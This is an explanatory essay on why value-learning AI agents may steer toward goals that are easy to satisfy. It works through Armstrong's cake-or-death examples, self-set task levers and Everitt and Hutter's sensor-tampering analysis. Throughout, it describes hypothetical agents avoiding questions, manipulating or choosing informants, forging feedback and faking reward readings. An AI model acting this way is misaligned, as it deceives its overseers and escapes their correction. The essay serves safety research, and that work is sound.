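# Why agents that learn their goals may favour goals that are easy to satisfy

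## What is a value learner, and what makes a goal cheap to satisfy?

A value learner is an AI agent that starts out unsure what goal it should pursue and works it out from evidence. Most of that evidence is about people, such as what they reply when the agent asks, how they behave, and which of two results they prefer. Researchers proposed such agents because it is very hard to specify a person's wishes in advance precisely enough for a machine. But if the agent earns its score on whichever goal it ends up with, it does better by ending up with a goal that is easy to score highly on, which may not be the goal its users have in mind.

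### Reward functions and policies

The argument uses a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A reward function gives each course of events a number for how good it is. (Some papers say "utility function"; the difference does not matter here.) For chess, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what has happened so far. Luck and other people also affect events, so the same policy can lead to different outcomes. Its expected reward is the average of the rewards for those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A chess policy that wins half its games, draws three in ten and loses the rest has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

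Few tasks have such a clearly defined reward function. Even a reward for a table-cleaning robot is hard to write. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), designers usually write a simple proxy, the agent finds a simple behaviour that scores well on it but isn't what they meant, the designers add conditions, and the cycle repeats. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that even small errors in a handwritten goal can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to narrow down a vast space of hypotheses. It therefore suggests using data to find the goal too. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares learning a goal from data to the way children learn values.

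### Dewey's proposal

The usual starting point is a design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an attempt to combine the strengths of two other designs. An ordinary reinforcement learner is easy to direct, because people only have to give it reward, but it maximises the reward signal it receives, not how good the state of the world is. A utility agent maximises a function that scores the state of the world, but somebody must first write that function. Dewey's agent also aims at the state of the world, but it does not yet know its reward function. It has a set of candidate reward functions, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

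The standard rule for revising the probabilities of candidate goals is Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that goal were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a user might ask an office assistant program to "write up" a meeting. Based on past experience, there is a 70% chance that the user wants a long report and a 30% chance that they want a short note. The user then mentions that the board will read the result, a remark three times as likely from someone who wants a report. The weights become 0.7 × 3 and 0.3 × 1, and after rescaling, the probability of the report goal rises to 87.5%.

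To choose an action, Dewey's agent looks ahead to every history, meaning every full record of actions and observations, that might follow. It works out how probable each reward function would be in the light of that history, averages the candidates' scores for the history using those probabilities, and weights the result by the chance that the history comes about. With h for a history and R for a reward function:

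value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h) ]

The probabilities inside the brackets are the ones the agent would hold after seeing all the evidence. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay, shows why with the example of a drone that has a sandwich to deliver and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. It can find out, for a small penalty to its score. A correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the drone judges deliveries by its present half-and-half mixture of the two possible reward functions, either address scores one half whatever it learns, so finding out only incurs the penalty. If it instead uses the reward function it will hold once it knows where the customer is, finding out is worth 1 minus the penalty.

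So looking ahead gives the agent a reason to learn. But h now appears in two places in the formula, so an action can raise the score either by making good things happen or by changing which function does the scoring. How much an action can change the scoring function depends on the learning process, the rule that supplies P(R | h). According to the same essay, Dewey noted that with well-behaved probabilities the agent cannot deliberately make one candidate more probable.

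### Where the evidence comes from

Answers to questions are the most direct evidence. Everitt and Hutter sketch a version in which the agent can ask its principal, the person it acts for, what to do in the present situation, perhaps with a penalty for asking. Some systems choose their own questions: *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes learners that find the situations they are least certain about and ask for more information there. A learner that can choose its questions decides whether to ask at all, and sometimes whom to ask, and each of these decisions affects what it comes to believe.

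Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. However, a large set of reward functions can fit the same observed policy, which Ng and Russell (2000) name as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a function that assigns zero to everything, which always fits because it makes every policy optimal.

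Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons between outputs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Nobody has a formula for how good a poem is, but a reader can still pick one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge an output to be. Its scores then serve as the reward for training another model. The most common method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores. No gap gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. People make these judgements in a hurry and under instructions. A labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, or reward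 a wrong answer for its confidence.

### Attainable value

Now take one candidate reward function R, and suppose that it is correct and that the agent knows it. The attainable value of R is the highest expected reward the agent could then get:

V(R) = the maximum, over all policies π, of E[R | π]

Rawat and Rust, like most of the field, call this quantity the optimal value. "Value" here means a numerical estimate of reward, whereas in "value learner" it has its everyday sense of what people care about. Lambert complains that papers on human feedback use both senses without always distinguishing them.

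A goal is cheap to satisfy if its attainable value is high compared with that of its rivals. Effort matters only to the extent that the reward function penalises it. The agent's abilities and surroundings matter a good deal, since a goal that is cheap to satisfy for an agent with a large library may be out of reach for an agent without one.

The comparison also needs a common scale, which the evidence does not supply. If an agent knows its reward function, doubling every reward or adding 100 to each doesn't change its behaviour, because the same policy is still optimal. We therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether a reward of 10 under one function is more than a reward of 1 under another. Comparisons between outputs leave a similar gap. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. The Bradley–Terry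 model shows why, since adding the same amount to both scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

An agent that is unsure between reward functions still has to add them together, so which goals are easy to satisfy depends partly on how the functions are scaled. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who hesitates between two careers. The function that favours banking gives a reward of 10 and the one that favours medicine gives 1, so banking is the easier goal to satisfy. Multiplying the medical function by 20 makes medicine the easier goal, although it wouldn't change the behaviour of a child who knew which function was correct.

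### How an easy goal gains an advantage

Go back to the office assistant, before any remark about the board. The report goal has a probability of 70%, and the designers score the results out of 10:

| | User wants a long report | User wants a short note |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes a long report | 5 | 1 |
| Assistant writes a short note | 2 | 9 |

This assistant writes good notes and mediocre reports. The attainable value of the note goal is 9, and that of the report goal is 5. Suppose that asking a question subtracts half a point because of the interruption. The expected value of asking, getting a truthful answer and following it is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 − 0.5 = 5.7.

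The agent can favour the note goal by steering the evidence. Suppose the designers have the assistant treat the note goal as correct by default if the user never states a preference. Staying silent is then worth 9 and asking is worth 5.7, so the assistant does not ask. Its predictions and arithmetic are correct, but it has chosen the history in which its score comes from the easier reward function. It could get the same result by asking a colleague who always answers "keep it short". Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's choice of actions can shift the expected result of the process in this way. This can happen only if the agent acts while its goal is still open. Developers usually learn the reward function at one stage and optimise for it at another, but Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with agents that do both at once.

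The method that fits a goal to the evidence can also favour the note, without the agent making any choice. Suppose the assistant learns only from old files, and the user mostly sent notes because there was no time for reports. If the method is based on the assumption that people generally achieve their aims, the assistant will infer that the user wants notes, because the files already satisfy that wish. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because many reward functions fit any record. Ng and Russell choose among these functions by picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, but a different rule could lead to a different goal from the same files.

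The easy goal may also count for more when the agent has to act before it knows which goal is right. Without the question and the default, the probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. Writing a report then has an expected score of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and writing a note has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. The assistant writes the note although the user probably wants a report. Nobody has slanted the evidence, and the choice may be sensible, since a user who wanted a note loses 8 points by getting a report, while a user who wanted a report loses only 3 by getting a note.

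The assistant's choice depends on those two differences, not on attainable value as such. If we add 100 to both entries under the note goal, its attainable value rises to 109, but the expected scores of the two documents both rise by 30, so the assistant's choice doesn't change. If the assistant can again ask its question, with the default applying when it stays silent, the extra 100 points make silence far more attractive, because silence secures all of them and an honest question secures them three times in ten. An agent therefore has a direct incentive to favour high attainable value if it can affect which function counts. If it can't, attainable value is at most a rough guide to how much weight a goal will carry.

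This behaviour differs from laziness, which better optimisation would cure. A lazy assistant knows the user wants a report but hands in a thin one, which might score 3 by its own reward function when it could have scored 5. The assistant that keeps quiet and writes an excellent note scores 9 by its own reward function, and better optimisation would make it more likely to find this strategy.

Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with a fixed reward signal, resembles a value learner steering its evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and, if it is intelligent enough, modifies its sensors so that they always report 1. That agent still aims to maximise the signal and has found an easier way to get a high reading, whereas a value learner that steers its evidence changes its belief about what its aim is. The two can coincide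 when the reward signal is the learner's only evidence about its goal, because forging the signal then also forges the evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that such a learner, without some further constraint on its actions, gives every action exactly the value that an ordinary reward maximiser would.

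## Why would an agent avoid asking what it should do?

The office assistant kept quiet because its designers had given it a convenient default. But an agent can have a reason to avoid a question even without such a default, when asking takes no time or resources and the answer will be honest. The standard example comes from Armstrong's online essay *Cake, or death!* (2012), named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. Armstrong's 2015 paper develops the example more fully.

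An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. One candidate reward function gives 1 for each cake and the other gives 1 for each death, and the agent assigns each a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. Before it starts, it can ask its programmer which is better, and the answer will settle the matter. The example is hypothetical and uses deaths only to make the bad choice obvious. The argument applies to any two candidate goals if one is easier to score well on.

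If the agent asks, it bakes one cake when the answer is "cake" and kills three people when the answer is "death". If it doesn't ask, it has to choose while giving each answer a probability of 0.5. One cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people.

### Judging the future by present values

In the naive version, the agent thinks either answer equally likely and scores every outcome with its present values, half cake and half death. In each score below, the cake function's share comes first:

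one cake, after hearing "cake" = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

three deaths, after hearing "death" = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

asking = the average of these two scores = 1

not asking = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask. If it did, the programmer might say "cake", and the agent would bake a single cake. It would then value that cake at 1, but it now values a cake at 0.5, and it could instead cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5 in total.

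The sandwich drone made the same mistake, but it avoided finding out only because of the penalty for doing so. Here one option is easier than the other, so asking lowers the score even without a penalty. According to Armstrong, an agent of this kind will generally resist changes to its values, because its later self will act on the new values, while the agent judges those actions by its current ones.

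He also warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. Dewey's formula weights each reward function by P(R | h), where the history h includes any answer the programmer gives. The naive agent instead uses the probability given only its past evidence and the action it is considering. In the history where the programmer says "cake", the agent will be certain about cake, but the naive calculation still scores that history as if the question were undecided. This looks harmless because the agent really doesn't know what it will hear when it chooses its action.

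The repair is to score each outcome by the values the agent would hold in that outcome:

asking = 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) + 0.5 × (0 × 0 + 1 × 3) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2

Not asking is still worth 1.5, but asking is worth half a point more, so the agent asks. Asking is worth more because, in the half of cases where cake is right, the agent now bakes a cake worth 1 instead of causing three deaths worth 0.

### Foreseeing the answer

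Suppose the repaired agent has watched its programmer for a while and is sure the answer will be "cake". It has not asked yet, and its values are still split evenly.

asking = 1 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 1

not asking = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent keeps quiet and kills three people. The fault is in its learning process, which changes the agent's values when it hears an answer but not when it works out what the answer would be. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated cake or death problem and compares it to plausible deniability. In *Value loading*, a short article from the same period, Dewey notes that the repaired formula avoids the earlier problem but not this one.

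The agent may avoid asking even when it isn't certain of the answer. If it thinks the answer will be "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3, or 3 − 2q. This is less than 1.5 when q is more than three quarters.

Making cake the easy option reverses the result. Let the agent be able to make three cakes or one death, and let it still be sure that the programmer will say "cake":

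| The programmer would say "cake" | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| It can make one cake or three deaths | Bakes one cake, scores 1 | Kills three people, scores 1.5 |
| It can make three cakes or one death | Bakes three cakes, scores 3 | Bakes three cakes, scores 1.5 |

In the bottom row, the agent bakes the same three cakes whether or not it asks, and asking only makes them count in full. Yet it would throw away one cake for the chance to ask, because two cakes that count in full score 2, more than the three score if it doesn't ask. As Armstrong points out, such an agent would scheme to get someone to confirm "cake", and the losses it accepted to do so could include great harm to people. So the agent avoids questions whose likely answer favours the harder goal and seeks out others too eagerly.

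One reader of *Cake, or death!* objected that an agent which is sure of the answer already has enough evidence to conclude that it is in the world where the programmer says "cake". The reply was that an agent which never asks isn't in that world, because in that world the programmer speaks. The reader accepted this, but added that the problem seems to go away if a "world" includes what would have happened under each of the agent's possible strategies.

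The disagreement is about whether the correct goal depends on what the programmer says or on what he would say if asked. Tying the goal to what he actually says is easier for designers, because his words are an input they can identify, but it also lets the agent decide whether it ever receives that input.

Designers have an easier job if they make the agent's goal depend on the words actually spoken, because those words are an input they can identify. But this also lets the agent decide whether it ever receives that input.

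Armstrong's later essay *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* gives a more familiar example. A child wants a cookie, strongly suspects that any parent would forbid it, and so takes it without asking. Suppose the child assigns 0 to leaving the cookie alone, 1 to taking it without having been forbidden, and −1 to taking it after a parent has said no. These values are coherent, and the child acts rationally on them. Armstrong objects that they are a poor model of learning right from wrong, because whether theft is wrong shouldn't depend on whether the thief asked.

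Commenters fairly objected that defying a direct order is often a separate offence, which parents punish more heavily because it reveals what the child knew. In such cases, asking changes how bad the act is. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect. The cake problem is a clearer example because the programmer's answer is only supposed to reveal which goal is correct.

### Choosing whom to ask

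An agent that has to ask someone what it should do can still choose whom to ask. Suppose 100 of 101 people would say "cake" and one would say "death", and the agent knows who would say which. It will believe the first person it asks. If it can produce either one cake or three deaths, asking any of the 100 is worth 1, asking nobody is worth 1.5, and asking the person who would say "death" is worth 3, so the agent asks that person.

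Making the agent choose at random whom to ask does not fully solve the problem. Asking a random person is worth (100 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 101, or about 1.02, so an agent that is free to stay silent would do so. If the agent also raised the next generation, it could change the odds. With 1,000 new people who all favour death, a random person would say "death" 91% of the time, and asking would be worth about 2.8.

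An agent with only one person to ask still has many ways to steer the answers. Armstrong suggests that an agent with a good model of people could question them when they were tired, or use ambiguous words and leading questions. It could also choose its examples. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple cases could ask about whichever one gets the verdict it needs.

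Choosing an informant more carefully can even make things worse. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 essay, describes an agent facing two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The agent plans to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to ask him and believe his answer. But by the time it has nearly identified the truthful guard, it may also have worked out that he would say "cake". If death is the easier goal, the agent does better by leaving before it is sure.

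### Conservation of expected ethics

Ordinary beliefs don't allow this kind of steering, and it helps to see why. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side averages the probabilities the agent might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is. This average equals the probability the agent holds now. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

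The office assistant example illustrates this rule. The assistant gave the report goal a probability of 70%. Suppose 60% of users who want a report mention the board, against 20% of those who want a note. The assistant then expects a mention with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. A mention would raise the probability of the report goal to 87.5%, and its absence would lower it to about 54%. The weighted average is 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7, the same as the starting probability. The assistant can therefore expect to learn something, but it can't expect the probability to rise or fall on average.

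Armstrong asks for the same property in an agent's views about its goal. For every reward function R and every action a,

E[ P(R | h) | a ] = P(R)

where h is the history that follows the action. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. It is close to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now. In a comment on a later essay of Armstrong's, Ryan Carey noted that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name "weak desire reflection".

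An agent that meets the condition can still learn. Asking a question may move the probability of the cake goal from one half to 0 or 1, provided the agent thinks beforehand that the two outcomes are equally likely. Everitt and Hutter, who adopt a version of the condition, give the example of looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

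A Bayesian agent doesn't necessarily satisfy the condition, though several of Armstrong's readers expected that it would. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, he explains that the rule for beliefs covers only facts that don't depend on the agent's decisions. No agent can choose an action to change its expectation of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but a sufficiently powerful one could change its expectation for next year by building or destroying pulsars. If the correct goal is whatever the programmer ends up saying, the agent can influence that too, so designers have to impose the condition themselves.

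Once they do, the agent that foresees the answer "cake" has no reason to avoid asking. It must already give the cake goal a probability of 1, so whether it asks or not, three deaths are worth nothing to it and one cake is worth 1. The agent with 101 informants can't keep its old rule, because asking one of the majority would raise the probability of the cake goal to 1, asking the dissenter would lower it to 0, and its current probability can't equal both. Its designers must decide beforehand how the 101 opinions bear on the goal, which the condition doesn't specify.

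The condition is not enough without the earlier repair. The naive agent met the condition, since the two answers were equally likely and the average stayed at one half, but it still refused to ask because it scored the future by its present values.

An agent that cannot steer what it learns can still be wrong. In the puzzle of the two guards, an agent could ask one of them at random straight away and believe him. Half the time it would believe the liar. *Learning and manipulating learning* still counts this as a proper learning process, because the agent cannot push the result towards the easier goal.

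### When the probabilities stay put

Conservation of expected ethics fixes the average weight that each goal receives but not the circumstances in which it receives that weight, so an agent can gain by having each goal count when it is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong shows this with a small change to the puzzle. The agent can now make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will learn which is the easy one before it has to act. Its values are split evenly between the two, so it will make three of whichever is easy, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

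Now a reliable source is about to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1:

| | Cake turns out easy | Death turns out easy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent listens | Cake goal has probability 0; makes one death, scores 1 | Cake goal has probability 1; bakes one cake, scores 1 |
| Agent avoids listening | Cake goal has probability ½; bakes three cakes, scores 1.5 | Cake goal has probability ½; makes three deaths, scores 1.5 |

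The two columns are equally likely, so the cake goal and the death goal each have an average probability of one half in both rows. This satisfies conservation of expected ethics, but the agent loses half a point by listening, so it will avoid the source if it can. If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, listening would be worth 3 and it would strongly want to listen.

The same could happen in an office. A colleague who knows the user well is about to tell the assistant that the user always wants whichever document takes more work. The remark favours neither reports nor notes, but an assistant that hears it can no longer get full marks for choosing the quick option.

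Armstrong's answer is to require conservation given any fact F, as well as overall:

E[ P(R | F, a) ] = P(R | F), for every reward function R, action a and fact F

Suppose F is the fact that death is easy. If the agent listens, the death goal has probability 0 given F. The stronger condition requires this probability to be 0 even if the agent doesn't listen. The agent will make the hard thing either way, so it gains nothing by not listening.

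The stronger condition rules out other abuses. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* (2016), another of Armstrong's essays, lists actions that the simple condition permits. One is to build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. Another is to build a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, both robots leave the average at one half. But given that a certain person would say "cake" if left alone, an honest question takes the cake goal to 1, random rewiring leaves it at one half on average, and reversal takes it to 0, so the three actions can't all meet the stronger condition.

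An agent that satisfies this condition, and scores each outcome by the values it would then hold, has no reason to avoid learning about its values and seeks information about them only to make better decisions. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use a related reflection principle to prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions.

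It is much less clear that anyone can build such an agent. Armstrong says that the stronger condition might be too strong to be useful, and that designers may have to restrict the facts it covers. Some restriction seems unavoidable, because "The programmer says 'cake' this afternoon" can't be true if the agent never asks, so the probability of a goal given both that fact and the agent not asking is undefined. Even with a shorter list of facts, designers would have to decide in advance how each one affects the probability of each candidate goal. Armstrong suggests that they might start with rough initial probabilities and adjust them until the equations hold, but he doesn't know whether this can work in general, or whether outliers would distort it.

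Designers might not want perfect neutrality. A new agent knows little about its goal, so Armstrong thinks it may be wise to give it an extra incentive to find out. That would bring back some of the original problem, because the agent would then avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already learned. His paper then describes a different design, value-change indifference, which compensates the agent for changes to its goal so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing them.

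## What does the agent do if it can produce the evidence itself?

An agent that chooses what to ask and whom to ask still depends on the answers people give. If it can also forge those answers, or rewire the sensor that receives them, it can make the evidence support any goal. *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) examines an extreme case, a household robot that can set its own task by pulling a lever.

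### A robot with two levers

The robot doesn't know whether its task is to cook or to wash, and initially gives each a probability of one half. It stands in the middle of a small flat, with two uncooked pizzas in the room to the north and a splatter of mud on the floor of the room to the south. It does the chore in a room as soon as it enters. The cooking reward function gives half a point for each pizza cooked, and the washing function gives half a point for cleaning up the mud. Both subtract 0.05 for every move that leaves the robot switched on. The robot can switch itself off by walking into a wall.

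A robot that knew its task was cooking would go north and switch itself off, scoring 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If it knew its task was washing, it would go south and switch itself off, scoring 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Cooking is therefore the easier goal to satisfy.

A lever one room to the west sets the task to washing, and a lever two rooms to the east sets it to cooking. The learning process gives a probability of 1 to whichever task the robot set last.

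Suppose the designers follow Dewey and score the whole record by the function the robot holds at the end. The robot's best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever, pull it and switch off. This takes five moves, four of which cost 0.05 each, and scores 0.80. Without the lever, the cooking would count for only half and the score would be 0.45. The walk to the lever does nothing for the flat, and Armstrong says the robot takes these extra steps purely to "justify" what it has already done. Cooking the pizzas and then stopping would score higher than this plan under both reward functions.

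The designers might instead score each event by the function the robot holds at that moment. The robot then pulls the cooking lever, cooks, crosses the flat to pull the washing lever, and washes. It makes ten moves, nine of which carry a penalty of 0.05 each, so it scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. This is more than the attainable value of either function.

| Robot's plan | By the cooking function | By the washing function | By the task it ends with | By its task at each moment |
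|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cook, pull cooking lever, stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Cook, wash, stop | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pull cooking lever, cook, pull washing lever, wash, stop | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The last two plans leave the flat in the same condition, and both reward functions give a higher score to the plan that ignores the levers. The robot makes six extra moves only because they change how it scores itself.

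Counting only future rewards doesn't fix this either. At the start, such a robot also plans to cook and then pull the cooking lever, which would score 0.80. But once it has cooked the pizzas, that reward is in the past, and pulling the lever can no longer earn it anything. The robot then abandons the plan it had correctly judged to be best, and instead washes the mud and switches off, which scores 0.60 over the whole record.

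A lever that sets the task is hardly evidence about the task. Designers would be unlikely to install one, but an agent may find something that works like one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's interference with the process that trains or updates its reward function. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent should be learning which of two things to collect, rocks or diamonds, but it discovers that it earns more if it rewrites its reward function and avoids correction.

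### A signal the agent can fake

Everitt and Hutter study a less artificial case, in which the reward signal is informative unless the agent tampers with it. In their design, called value reinforcement learning, the agent uses this signal as evidence about which reward function is correct. It acts once and receives one reward.

The agent's action leads to a state s. In chess, for example, s includes both the position on the board and the condition of the agent's sensors. A judge gives the state an inner reward, which is the value the correct reward function assigns to s. The agent sees only the observed reward r, which is the result of applying a delusion function to the inner reward. This function leaves the inner reward unchanged if the sensors work properly, but turns every inner reward into 1 if the agent has rewired the sensors to show 1.

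The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen and what the agent will observe: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing r in that state. C covers which reward function is correct. It starts with a prior probability C(u) for each candidate u, and it implies a probability for each reward:

C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over all candidates u for which u(s) = r

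The agent updates C by Bayes' rule. When it observes r in state s, it discards every candidate that assigns s a value other than r and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

This update treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, which is wrong if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The designers can't switch to the inner reward, because the agent has no access to it. They also may not be able to tell the agent which states involve a faulty sensor, especially if it represents the world inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. B can still predict what a rewired sensor will show, so the agent can foresee a false reading with perfect accuracy and still learn from it under this update.

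### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter give a worked example with two possible results, a neutral position and a loss for the agent. There are two candidate reward functions:

| | Prior probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (correct) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can choose either result and set its sensor to any position. In the neutral position both candidates give 0, so the action is worth 0 whichever one the agent ends up believing.

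If the agent loses and leaves the sensor alone, it expects to see −1 with probability 2/3, which would confirm u₁, and 1 with probability 1/3, which would confirm u₂. Losing is then worth (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, so the neutral position is better.

But the agent can also lose and set the sensor to show 1. Only u₂ gives 1 for a loss, so the probability of u₂ after the reading is

C(u₂ | loss, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

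The probability of u₁ falls to 0, so the agent scores the loss entirely by u₂ and values it at 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. It therefore loses on purpose and fakes the reading, although its prior correctly made u₁ twice as likely as u₂.

The same thing happens with any set of candidates, which is why this learner is no better than a plain reward maximiser. After the update, the only candidates left are those that give the state exactly the number the agent observed. Every one of them scores the state at r, so their weighted average is also r:

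Σᵤ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r

The agent's value for an action is therefore just the reward it expects to observe. Its reasoning about reward functions no longer affects the calculation, so it picks the action with the highest expected reading. The learner does need at least one candidate function that fits the reading. In the chess example, it can't use a faked 1 in the neutral position because neither function gives 1 there, while a plain reward maximiser would gain equally from faking it in either position. With a large enough set of candidates, some function will fit almost any reading.

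Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem with other kinds of evidence, such as a person's behaviour or advice. An office assistant that forged a message from its user asking for a short note would be doing what the chess agent does. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an advanced agent that learns its reward function while acting may likewise be tempted to influence the training data so that they point towards a function that is simple to optimise.

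### Allowing only consistent actions

The faked reading has a detectable feature. According to C, a loss should produce a reading of 1 with probability 1/3, because that is the probability of u₂. According to B, the rewired sensor will show 1 with certainty. Everitt and Hutter use this mismatch to rule the action out. They call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

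B(r | s) = C(r | s)

and they let the agent choose only among such actions. The designers don't have to list the ways in which an agent could tamper with its sensors, or find out how it represents them. They only have to compare two probabilities that the agent already computes.

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Take any state that a permitted action might lead to, and average the agent's later probability for a candidate u over the readings it expects:

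Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Here C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives state s the number r, and 0 otherwise. Because the action is permitted, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel. This leaves C(u) multiplied by the sum of C(r | s, u) over all r. Each function gives a state exactly one number, so that sum is 1 and the average is C(u), the probability the agent started with. This is a version of conservation of expected ethics, and it holds separately in each state the agent might reach. The agent therefore can't arrange for u₂ to gain weight only in the states where u₂ is easy to satisfy.

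Putting this average back into the agent's value for an action gives

V(a) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears, so a permitted action gains nothing from a better reading. The agent has to improve the actual state, as judged by its current probabilities. In the chess example, losing is again worth −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer prefers to lose.

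An agent that maximised this last formula directly, without the constraint, would agree with the constrained agent on a single action. Over many steps, it would never learn if it never revised C(u). If it revised C(u) after each reward, it would resist learning for the same reason as the naive agent in the cake example. Everitt and Hutter note that it might even remove its own ability to learn. The constrained agent avoids this because it still scores outcomes by the probabilities it will hold after seeing the evidence. The formula describes what that rule reduces to once the agent can no longer gain by tampering.

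Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a simulation with ten candidate reward functions and 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor settings. One setting showed the true reward, one reversed its sign, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3, the highest possible reward. The agents could move straight to any state. The plain reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained learner could choose only permitted actions, which all kept the sensor accurate under most configurations of the simulation. The simulation confirms that the algebra works when implemented in a program. It is weak evidence about more realistic agents, because both agents received a complete model of their small world, including what each broken sensor would show.

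### What the constraint depends on

B and C have to agree whenever the sensor is sound. Otherwise, the test may forbid honest actions or permit dishonest ones. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B using a few states where the designers are sure the sensor is sound, such as those in supervised laboratory runs. In each of these states, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total probability of the candidates that assign that reward to the state. This gives a set of equations for the unknown priors. In the simulation, which had seven possible rewards and ten candidates, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the priors almost exactly.

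It is much less clear how to do this for an agent with a vast or infinite set of candidates. Perhaps no prior over them matches B perfectly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how close a match has to be. The designers could start from C and build B to fit, but they would have to specify how every possible sensor fault alters the reward. If they could do that, they could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly and wouldn't need the constraint.

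The set of candidates can also give the agent a reason to tamper. Suppose one candidate gives a high score to any state in which the sensor shows a high number. It fits every reading, genuine or faked, so no observation can count against it, and it directly rewards tampering. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the agent from tampering to shift its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest using candidates that depend little or not at all on the condition of the sensors. They also hope that a candidate that rewards tampering would have too little prior weight to matter.

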